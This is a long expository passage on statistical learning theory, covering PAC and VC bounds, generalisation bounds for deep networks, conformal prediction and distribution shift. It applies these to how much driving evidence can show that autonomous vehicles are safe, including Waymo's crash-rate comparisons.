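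For an ordinary stopped van, both rules predict braking, so the ratio is 1 and even a million such encounters leave the engineer's odds unchanged. For an overhanging load, only rule A predicts that the car will brake in time. If each rule's predictions come true 95 per cent of the time, one successful stop multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, and two multiply them by 361. An engineer who began at 10 to 1 against rule A would then end at about 36 to 1 in favour of it. Only encounters on which the rules' predictions differ can change the odds, and for a rare case the data may contain two of these or none.

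People who start from different assumptions will tend to agree about common cases once they have seen enough driving, provided that none of them ruled out the truth at the start, but they may never agree about rare cases, where the answer depends mostly on the odds they assigned before seeing the evidence. According to Sterkenburg, the established view among Bayesians is that such starting points have no absolute justification. They need not be arbitrary, though. What an engineer should believe about the software before seeing it drive depends on what training tends to produce, which depends on the architecture, the earlier training, the objective and (as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 showed) the seed. A human driver's expectations about solid objects also have causes, some of which predate any driving lesson.

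Developers can also change the bias deliberately, for example by adding a hand-written rule that treats any large, solid lidar reflection in the car's path as an obstacle, whatever category the network gives it. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that training a model to meet requirements of this kind need not lower its ordinary test score. The rule would also make the car brake for some harmless things, and its support would come almost entirely from physics and the designers' judgement about roads rather than from the million stopped vehicles.

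## What learning theory guarantees from a finite sample

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's defence of learning algorithms relied on generalisation bounds, theorems that limit a rule's error on new cases, given its error on a sample and some stated assumptions. The simplest bound takes a few lines to prove, and the proof shows which assumption each step needs. The bound belongs to PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a theory that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant started in 1984. A learner is probably approximately correct if it probably ends up with a rule that is right about most cases.

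### A finite set of candidate rules

Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set *H* of rules, one of which labels every case correctly. The learner draws *m* labelled cases and picks any rule that agrees with all of them. A rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new case. The user chooses ε, the largest acceptable error, and δ, the largest acceptable probability that the sample leaves the learner with a rule whose error is above ε.

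Call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε. The learner can fail only if some bad rule agrees with the whole sample. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, limits the chance of this in three steps:

1. A bad rule labels one random case correctly with a probability below 1 − ε. It therefore gets all *m* independent cases right with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no greater than e^(−ε*m*).
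2. There are at most |*H*| bad rules, where |*H*| is the number of rules in *H*. The probability that at least one of them survives is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives *m* = (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

With 2¹⁰⁰ rules (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), a maximum error of one in 1,000, and δ = 0.05, ln|*H*| is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the learner needs 72.3 ÷ 0.001, or about 72,300 cases. The chance that a particular rule with a higher error rate fits all of those cases is below 4 in 10³². Even with 2¹⁰⁰ rules, the chance that any such rule fits them all is therefore below 0.05.

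The formula uses only the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling the set adds just 693 cases. Greater confidence also requires relatively few extra cases, as reducing δ from one in 20 to one in a million raises the total to about 83,000. Greater accuracy requires many more, because the number of cases grows in proportion to 1/ε. For an error of at most one in 100 million (ε = 10⁻⁸) and δ of one in 20, the same 2¹⁰⁰ rules require about 7.2 billion cases.

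The assumption that *H* contains a perfect rule is very strong, as Sterkenburg points out. Without it, the usual guarantee is that every rule's true error exceeds its error on the sample by no more than ε, so the rule that does best on the sample is probably close to the best in the set. This guarantee needs far more data, because the random fluctuation in an observed error rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality gives *m* = (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2ε². The table compares the two versions with the case of a single rule, for δ = 0.05.

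| What the user assumes | Cases for ε = 0.001 | Cases for ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance, makes no errors on the sample | 3,000 | 300 million |
| 2¹⁰⁰ rules, one of which is perfect | 72,000 | 7.2 billion |
| 2¹⁰⁰ rules, none of which need be perfect | 36 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |

The first row describes an ordinary test on held-out data. Training has finished, so the engineer is checking one network and no longer has to account for the others that training might have picked.

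### Where the uniformity assumption enters

Step 1 multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the cases are independent draws from one distribution. The conclusion treats ε as the error on future cases, which requires future cases to come from that same distribution. This is the uniformity assumption in statistical form, and it is a premise of the theorem that the proof does not support.

The proof also assumes that some rule in *H* is correct, which is part of the learner's inductive bias, and that the sample labels are correct. The user must fix *H* before looking at the sample. Someone who studies the data and then invents a rule to fit them would have to count all the rules that other samples might have suggested. Finally, the learner has to find a rule that fits, and the theorem doesn't provide a method. Aaronson notes that for some natural classes of rule, any efficient method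 of finding one would also break widely used encryption systems, so a learner could have enough data and still have no practical way to find a rule that fits them.

Goodman's riddle shows why the theorem needs the same-distribution premise. If the date of examination is a recorded feature, every emerald in the sample has a date before *t*, and every emerald whose color we want to predict has a later one. The later emeralds then come from a different distribution, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

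The theorem is consistent with the no-free-lunch results, and both apply to the road debris example. There were eight kinds of object and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Even if *H* contains all of them, so that the learner has no bias, the formula guarantees an error of at most 10 per cent from 86 random cases, because 86 draws will probably include nearly all the common kinds of object. Averaged over the rules, the learner still has no better than an even chance on a kind it has not seen, but the unseen kinds together probably make up less than 10 per cent of encounters. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the learner is wrong about every rare kind it has not seen.

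Twenty yes/no features define about a million kinds of object. The unbiased learner needs 727 million cases to reach an error of one in 1,000, while a learner restricted to 2¹⁰⁰ rules needs 72,000. Those 72,000 cases cover at most 7 per cent of the kinds, so the learner's rule has to be right about many kinds that were not in the sample, unless a small group of kinds accounts for most of the objects on the road. This is possible only because the user excluded nearly all possible rules in advance.

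### VC dimension

Many useful classes of rule are infinite, such as all the rules that divide a plane with a straight line. The formula fails for these classes because ln|*H*| is infinite. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a replacement for it, the VC dimension. A class of rules *shatters* a group of cases if, for every way of labelling those cases yes or no, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the class can shatter.

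The two classes of debris rule from the earlier example have eight rules each but different VC dimensions. One class contains the six single-feature rules along with "always yes" and "always no". It shatters three objects, one only tall, one only moving and one only dark, because its eight rules give these objects all eight possible labellings. Its VC dimension is therefore 3. In the other class, each rule marks exactly one kind of object to avoid. No rule labels two different kinds yes, so the VC dimension of this class is 1.

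Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives the general figure as *d* + 1 for flat boundaries in a space of *d* features. It also links VC dimension to falsifiability. Once there are more cases than the VC dimension, some labellings would refute every rule in the class, so a good fit is no longer guaranteed and begins to count as evidence.

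Aaronson reports the corresponding bound, that the number of cases needed is at most (*K* × VC dimension ÷ ε) × ln(1/δε), for a fixed constant *K*. If the VC dimension is infinite, for any sample size there is some distribution on which the learner fails. He concludes that finite VC dimension is, in some sense, necessary and sufficient for scientific induction to be possible. This conclusion applies to guarantees that must hold for every distribution. A learner with a very rich class of rules may still do well on the distribution it faces, as large neural networks do.

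### A partial answer to Hume

The philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced this idea of success to philosophers in a series of lectures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*. He and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni developed it in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007) and summarise their case in a symposium on the book, Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009).

Some philosophers justify inductive methods by adjusting methods and beliefs until the two fit together. Harman and Kulkarni think the results are fragile, and ask how probable it is that a method's conclusions are correct. For empirical risk minimisation over a class of finite VC dimension, this question has a mathematical answer that does not depend on experience and holds whatever distribution the i.i.d. cases come from. Harman and Kulkarni call this "one sort of response" to the problem of induction and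 say they do not mean it as a complete theory.

The claim is right but more modest than it may sound, because its proof assumes that the data are i.i.d. Hume could accept the proof and still ask why anyone believes that assumption. But the assumption is specific enough that people can look for evidence against it.

The statistician Glenn Shafer doubts that the premise is often reasonable. In his contribution to Abstracta, he recalls a 1703 letter in which Jacob Bernoulli explained to Leibniz how past deaths reveal the chance that a young person will outlive an old one. Leibniz replied that new diseases appear, so no number of observed deaths limits what may happen later. Shafer adds that the datasets researchers use to compare learning methods generally fail statistical tests of exchangeability, the slightly weaker condition that the order of the cases does not affect their probability. Researchers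 commonly shuffle the data before applying methods that assume exchangeability.

Harman and Kulkarni reply that some problems, such as reading handwritten postcodes, come close enough to the ideal, and that the basic theory works well enough if conditions change slowly. This seems fair for postcodes, but Shafer's point about shuffling is more worrying for driving. If engineers shuffle a year of recordings and then split them into training and test data, both sets will contain the same snowstorm and roadworks. The test then measures performance on another sample of the same year. Training on January to September and testing on October to December would at least expose the system to some change.

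Michael Strevens, another contributor, objects that this approach justifies methods, not the beliefs they produce. A nervous air passenger wants to hear that there is good reason to think the theory of aerodynamics is true. The learning theorist can say only that the theory came from a method that will eventually find the truth. Harman and Kulkarni answer that the data and the features of a new case do support a particular classification of that case. The finite-sample bound helps them, since it applies after 72,000 cases and not only in the long run. But part of the objection survives, because the 95 per cent in the bound is the proportion of possible samples on which the method succeeds, not the probability that the particular rule it chose is a good one.

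Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's (2008) review of Harman and Kulkarni's book *Reliable Reasoning* draws attention to a weaker guarantee that the book also uses. A method is universally consistent if its error approaches the lowest possible error as the data accumulate, whatever the distribution. Nobody can calculate in advance how much data this will take. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show how well a method performs after any particular number of cases, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to release its cars.

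### Bounds for neural networks

The classical bounds are too loose to be informative for large neural networks. ResNet-50, the image classifier in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, has about 25 million parameters, each commonly stored in 32 bits, which allows 2 to the power of 800 million different networks. With 1.2 million training images, the version of the bound that does not require a perfect rule guarantees only that the error on new images will exceed the error on the training images by no more than about 1,500 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because error can never exceed 100 per cent. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) gives the example of a guarantee that the error is below 200 per cent.

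In an experiment published in 2016, Zhang and colleagues took a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, replaced the labels with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on the result. The networks learned the random labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new pictures. With the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training set, and they classified most new pictures correctly. No measure that depends only on the class of available rules can explain this difference, because the class was the same both times. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), bounds based on VC dimension and similar measures are still often vacuous for modern networks.

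Newer bounds depend on which network the training actually found. Suppose that, before seeing the data, the user fixes a code that describes each possible network by a string of bits. A network with a description of *L* bits gets a share of the permitted failure probability δ equal to 2^(−*L*), so short descriptions get large shares. The earlier proof then gives

true error ≤ training error + √((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2*m*).

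The total number of networks no longer appears in the formula. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that the bound also places no restriction on how the user picked the network. The choice of network affects the bound only through the network's fit to the data and the probability that the prior, here the code, gave it beforehand.

This formula correctly gives no guarantee for the random labels. Anyone who has the photographs and a network that has memorised their labels can reconstruct the labels, so the network's description can hardly be shorter than the labels themselves. For 50,000 random choices among ten categories, that is about 166,000 bits. The formula then gives an upper limit of 107 per cent on the error, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. A network trained on real labels may have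 a much shorter description, because real labels follow patterns.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. The user chooses a prior distribution before training, and training leads to a second distribution, for instance the final network with random noise added to its parameters. The penalty depends on how much the second distribution differs from the prior. A network that still works when its parameters are slightly wrong doesn't need precise parameters, so the penalty is small. According to *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), most non-vacuous bounds for deep networks rely on either compression or this kind of perturbation.

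Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, trace the progress of these methods. Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds in 2017, and Zhou and colleagues used compression in 2019. Such results mostly concerned small networks or networks with added randomness. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models the size of GPT-2 and LLaMA 2.

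*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best bounds so far for language models with billions of parameters. Earlier methods mostly stored each parameter less precisely, which needs about 4 bits per parameter even if the model learned very little. Requential coding instead records how to train the model. A "student" model generates candidate training texts from its current predictions, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce from a known seed. A "teacher" model, which has usually trained on real data, selects one batch of candidates, and the student trains on it. The code records only the selection, which takes very few bits when the teacher and student nearly agree. Someone with the list of selections can repeat the process and recover the student without the teacher.

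The resulting code takes about 1 bit per parameter for models trained with the most efficient balance of size and data. With 20 training tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common ratio, the penalty in the formula above is roughly 26 percentage points at 4 bits per parameter and 13 at 1 bit, if we treat the tokens as independent cases with a loss between 0 and 1. Qiu and colleagues also find that their bound gets tighter as models grow, whereas one would expect from parameter count alone that larger models are harder to certify.

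These guarantees often cover a stand-in for the network that people use. Than and Phan note that a tight bound for a compressed network may imply little about the original, because there is generally no bound on the difference between them. Qiu and colleagues' bound covers a student network rather than the teacher it learns from. *Escaping Parameter Space* tries to connect its stand-in to the network. The stand-in labels each input by a vote of the examples that the network represents most similarly. The paper then derives a guarantee for the network itself from held-out error, the agreement between these votes and the network, and the stability of training.

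A test set is usually a simpler and better way to find out how well a finished network performs. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 held-back images are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error. The newer bounds are more useful for explaining why networks generalise at all, and for problems where labelled examples are too scarce to hold any back.

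### Average error and rare kinds of scene

All of these bounds limit the average error, the sum of *p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ over every kind of encounter. If the sum is at most ε, no single term can exceed ε, so the failure probability *e*ᵢ for kind *i* is at most ε/*p*ᵢ. For a kind that occurs once in 100,000 encounters, an error bound of one in 10,000 gives *e*ᵢ ≤ 10. Since a probability is never above 1, the bound is consistent with failure on every instance of that kind, or even of ten such kinds at once.

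To guarantee that the system fails in at most one in ten scenes of that kind, the bound on the average error would have to be one in a million. With 2¹⁰⁰ rules, one of them perfect, reaching that bound takes about 72 million cases. If such scenes occur once in 10 million encounters, the same guarantee requires a bound of ε = 10⁻⁸ and the 7.2 billion cases calculated earlier.

The learner could also study the rare scenes separately. For overhanging loads alone, with ε = 0.1, the formula gives a sample size of 723. If these loads make up one in 100,000 encounters, a fleet would have to record about 72 million encounters to find that many, the same total as before. Most of the work is therefore in finding the scenes. Engineers could avoid the search by staging them, but they would then need a reason to think the staged loads are like a random sample of those on the road.

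### Prediction sets and individual cases

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed, attaches a margin of error to each prediction and works for any model and any distribution. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the rearmost point of a stopped vehicle. Engineers measure the true distances to 999 vehicles that were not used in training and rank the network's errors by size. If the 900th smallest error is 0.4 metres, the system reports each new distance as its estimate plus or minus 0.4 metres. As long as the new vehicle is exchangeable with the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the reported range contains the true distance at least 90 per cent of the time.

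The 90 per cent is again an average over vehicles. If the network ignores overhanging loads, it will place the rear of the low-loader several metres too far away. The true distance will then be outside the range every time, but the overall figure will hardly change.

A range that was right 90 per cent of the time for each individual kind of vehicle would be much more useful. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that, when features vary continuously, no method can guarantee this for every distribution unless its ranges are typically infinitely wide. The reason is similar to the no-free-lunch argument. The earlier data almost certainly contain no exact copy of the new case, so they can't rule out that distances behave differently at just that point.

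Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, considered a weaker guarantee of 90 per cent coverage within every group that makes up at least a fraction *p* of all cases. They found that a method can do essentially no better than to widen its ranges until the overall miss rate is 0.1 × *p*. For groups as small as one in 100,000 cases, this rate is one in a million, the same figure that the bound on average error gave.

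Better results are possible for groups that engineers identify in advance. They can calibrate overhanging loads separately, and nine examples are enough for a 90 per cent range, with the largest of the nine errors setting its width. This helps only if the engineers have thought of overhanging loads and the car can recognise one on the road. If the network fails to detect the turbine blade, the car will use the range for ordinary lorries.

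Further assumptions about the world can support claims about individual cases. In *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples*, Sapir (2025) argues that practical learning depends on one such assumption, that cases with similar features usually have similar outcomes. She rejects statistical learning theory as a description of practice, partly because it concerns ever larger samples. That criticism applies to consistency results but not to the finite bound, which holds for a sample of 72,000. Her assumption is plausible for most traffic and explains why people expect a new model of van to behave like the old ones. It is least reliable for exceptions. A low-loader carrying a blade may look much like one without it in most of the image, but the car has to stop several metres earlier.

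### When the distribution changes

When a company takes its cars to a new city, the bounds so far no longer apply, because the test cases came from the old one. Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, derived a bound for this situation. For any rule *h* in the class,

error of *h* in the new city ≤ error of *h* in the old city + *D* + λ.

*D* is the largest difference, across all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree in the old city and how often they disagree in the new one. Each rule also has a total error, which is its error in the old city plus its error in the new one. λ is the smallest total error of any rule in the class, so it is low only if some single rule works well in both cities.

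Let *h*\* be the rule with the smallest total error across the two cities. Whenever *h* is wrong in the new city, either *h*\* is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so the error of *h* there is at most the error of *h*\* plus the frequency of disagreement. That frequency is at most *D* higher than in the old city, where it is at most the sum of the two rules' errors, because two rules can disagree only when at least one is wrong. The error of *h* in the new city is therefore at most its error in the old city plus *D* plus λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of *h*\* in the two cities.

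Engineers can estimate the first term from labelled cases in the old city. They can estimate *D* from unlabelled recordings in both cities, because they can count how often two rules disagree without knowing which is right. Estimating the third term, λ, requires correct labels from the new city, because λ depends on how often rules are wrong there.

The road debris example shows that no amount of unlabelled recording can replace those labels. Suppose that the recorded features of debris have the same distribution in both cities, so *D* is zero, and that 5 per cent of the debris in each city is flat and pale. In the old city the flat, pale objects are sheets of cardboard, which a car can safely drive over. In the new one they are slabs of ice that have slid off lorry roofs, which a car must avoid. The rule "avoid tall objects" makes no errors in the old city but is wrong 5 per cent of the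 time in the new one. Every rule is wrong about the flat, pale objects in one city or the other, so λ is at least 5 per cent. If the flat, pale objects in the new city had also been cardboard, λ would have been zero and the recorded features would have looked the same.

*D* can be estimated, but it can still be a problem. A class of rules as flexible as a large network may include two rules that agree on all images from the old city and disagree on all images from the new one, perhaps because the street signs differ. *D* is then close to 1 and the bound is vacuous. With a less flexible class, *D* can be too small to reflect failures on rare scenes. If the only change is that overhanging loads, previously absent, now appear once in 100,000 encounters, *D* is at most 1 in 100,000. The bound then correctly allows the average error to rise by very little, even if the system gets every overhanging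 load wrong.

The distribution can also change when people act on the predictions. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson give the example of a rule that predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. The rule may be accurate, but it would stop being so if the government had everyone's clothes washed. Something similar can happen when a company trains driving software on recordings of human drivers. The recordings contain the situations that human drivers get into, and a car that leaves larger gaps or brakes later will get into different ones.

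Engineers who have labelled cases from the new conditions can test the system on them directly, so they don't need to estimate λ. If the system handled about 3,000 random encounters in the new city without a mistake, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its average error there is at most one in 1,000, but those encounters would probably include no overhanging loads.

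## What a record of safe operation can show

The test in the new city needed only about 3,000 encounters because the engineers were checking one finished system rather than every system that training might have produced. Whatever rule the software follows, it has some failure rate on the roads it uses, and driving on those roads samples that rate directly. The engineers still have to assume uniformity, but only that the same software will be used on similar roads, in similar traffic and weather, and in similar proportions to those in the past.

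A driving record also includes rare cases at their natural frequency, even those that no engineer has thought of. If overhanging loads caused one serious crash every 10 million miles, a fleet that drove 270 million miles would probably have had about 27 such crashes. A much smaller total of serious crashes would be strong evidence against a hazard of that size. But the record doesn't show why crashes happen at the rate they do, so it is little help in predicting how the cars will do on freeways or in a city with snow.

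### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same small probability *F* of failing in every mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on the others. As in the PAC proof, the probability that it covers *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−*Fn*). This equals 0.05 when *Fn* = ln 20, or about 3.0. If *F* were greater than 3/*n*, a clean record of *n* miles would therefore have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Statisticians say that such a record shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that *F* is at most 3/*n*. (As with the learning bounds, this is not a 95 per cent probability that *F* is that low.)

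*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND research institute, applies this bound to deaths on American roads. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3.0 divided by 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

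Even a fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would probably fail this test. It would cause an average of 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only about a 9 per cent chance of causing none.

### Showing that a car is better than a human driver

To show an improvement, engineers have to let the deaths happen and count them. Suppose a fleet's true rate is 20 per cent below the human one. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. The fleet's count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 99), so the gap of 25 is about 2.5 standard deviations. Kalra and Paddock require a gap of that size because 1.645 standard deviations are needed for 95 per cent confidence and another 0.842 for an 80 per cent chance that the fleet passes. With *H* for the human rate and λ for the fleet's, the number of miles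 is

*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*H* − λ))².

The report also gives 5 billion miles for the same 20 per cent improvement, but that calculation leaves out the 0.842, so a fleet that was 20 per cent safer would have only an even chance of proving it. A third figure, 8.8 billion miles, is the distance needed to measure a fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent, without comparing it with human drivers. That measurement requires about 96 deaths. The table gives the results for three kinds of harm, with the human rates per 100 million miles in brackets.

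| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

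The last calculation gives 215 billion miles for a 5 per cent reduction in deaths. Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because the calculations treat the human rate as known. Police records miss many injuries and crashes. The death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that is safer than this year's drivers might not be safer than those of ten years later.

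They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since driven enough miles to pass every figure in the two right-hand columns. This does not refute their conclusion, because Waymo collected most of the evidence by running a taxi service.

### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers had met the same difficulty. Regulators commonly want catastrophic failures of an airliner's flight controls to be rarer than one in a billion hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing this takes 3 billion hours of operation without such a failure, or over 340 years for a thousand copies running continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could establish failure rates this low for software.

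They also considered a popular remedy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If two versions each failed independently on one input in 1,000, both would fail on only one input in a million. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, much as the retrained image networks did. Developers would therefore have to demonstrate independence, which at these rates takes as much testing as before.

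Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an assessor starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *s* hours is

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*).

A system that has run for *t* hours without failing thus has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing, and a 95 per cent chance of running for another *t*/19. On this reasoning, if a fleet had driven 271 million miles without a certain kind of failure, that failure would have an even chance of occurring in the next 271 million miles and a 5 per cent chance of occurring in the next 14 million. Greater confidence requires evidence other than the record, such as an analysis of the design.

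### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with a driving record, but it normally requires a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate before the test. Hardly anyone can justify a prior that detailed, and the result depends heavily on it when failures are few. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few beliefs from the assessor that the evidence supports. It then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that leaves the least confidence in the system after the test.

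In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) considered an assessor who is 90 per cent confident before road testing that a car has met its design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor also believes that no car can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. The car then drives *n* miles without a death, and the assessor uses this record to test the claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

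The worst prior puts all of the 90 per cent on the goal itself, because that is the highest rate that still meets it and so makes a clean record least likely. It puts the other 10 per cent just above the human rate, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the initial odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim grow to

9 × e^(*n* × (human rate − goal)).

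For 95 per cent confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1. The two rates differ by 1.079 × 10⁻⁸, so an assessor who starts at odds of 9 to 1 needs *n* = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (1.079 × 10⁻⁸), or about 69 million miles. An assessor who starts only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million, and one who starts at evens needs 273 million, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure.

A single death greatly increases the mileage required. With the same 90 per cent belief, the formula gives about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. The worst prior now puts the 90 per cent at a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, which makes a death extremely unlikely, so the death is strong evidence for the unsafe alternative. Much of the increase comes from the very low floor of 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor could rule out rates below the design goal, about 500 million miles would be enough. An assessor with no evidence about how good the best imaginable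 car might be must allow for such low rates to be conservative, although it seems odd for so much to depend on them.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simple safety systems without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They admit that nobody yet knows how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want. The method never supports a claim stricter than the design goal, however many clean miles the car drives, because the assessor's only stated belief about rates below that goal is the floor.

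The result is not conservative in every sense. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out that the worst prior depends on the claim, the observations and the statistical model, so the most cautious prior for one question may not be the most cautious for another. They also cite earlier work in which slightly relaxing the assumption of independent trials changed the answers considerably.

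### Records that leave out the kind of failure

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), the same researchers, Salako and Muhammad, found that even this cautious method can mislead when a record leaves out detail. In their example, a monitor checks each path a car's planner proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but its log records only that an error occurred, not which kind.

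Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the monitor meets a strict target for its total error rate, but has no evidence about how the total divides between false alarms and missed dangers. This missing evidence makes no difference if the log records no errors, but it can matter after a single false alarm. A monitor that meets the target might be one that almost never gives a false alarm, and under the worst prior, a false alarm is practically impossible for such a monitor. The guaranteed confidence therefore drops to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. If the analysis counts only "one error" and ignores its type, it leaves out this possibility, and confidence appears able to recover.

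Confidence can recover after an error if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of error. In one example, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then an error. It needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence if the analysis accounts for the kind of error, and about a thousandth as many if it does not. An assessor whose log doesn't record the kind of error would therefore approve the monitor much earlier than the more detailed analysis would justify. Salako and Muhammad propose doing the calculation for every combination of errors consistent with the log and using the lowest confidence.

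These are worst cases, and the target rates are illustrative rather than taken from a real car. The same paper examines an error-free run in which the assessor doubts that the monitor's decisions are independent. As the run gets longer, the guaranteed confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. The fall makes sense because a monitor that fails in bursts, whenever it meets a certain condition, would also produce a long clean run if that condition had not yet come up.

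### Waymo's 271.3 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The table gives crashes per million miles from Waymo's analysis and approximate counts calculated from the differences it published.

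| Outcome | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain these gaps. With three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95 per cent upper limit on Waymo's rate is 7.75 ÷ 271.3, or 0.029 per million miles, which is still about 86 per cent below the benchmark. (For three failures, 7.75 replaces the 3.0 in the zero-failure bound.) The same limit applies to each individual hazard. Overhanging loads, for example, cannot have been causing serious crashes in Waymo's cars much more often than once in 35 million miles, averaged over the driving in the record.

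It is harder to judge whether the benchmark is fair. The benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, and covers passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so the results apply only to surface streets. They also include little driving in snow, because none of Waymo's cities gets much of it.

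Crash rates for Waymo cars and human drivers have to be measured in the same units. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds only one vehicle to Waymo's count. Nationally there are about 1.8 vehicles per crash, so dividing the number of human crashes by miles driven would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they should. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police data do not count such vehicles either. This means a crash between two other drivers swerving around a stopped Waymo would not be counted.

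Waymo makes two main corrections:

- **Unreported crashes.** The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74 per cent. The figures for airbags and serious injuries have no such correction.
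- **Location.** Busy districts have more crashes per mile, and robotaxis spend more time in them. Waymo weights the human rate in each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there.

The benchmark does not correct for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. This probably biases the comparison against Waymo. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says its fleet does proportionally about four times as much overnight driving as the average human, and crash rates are higher late at night.

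Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars over 25 million miles with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury and 86 per cent fewer for property damage. No comparable rate exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

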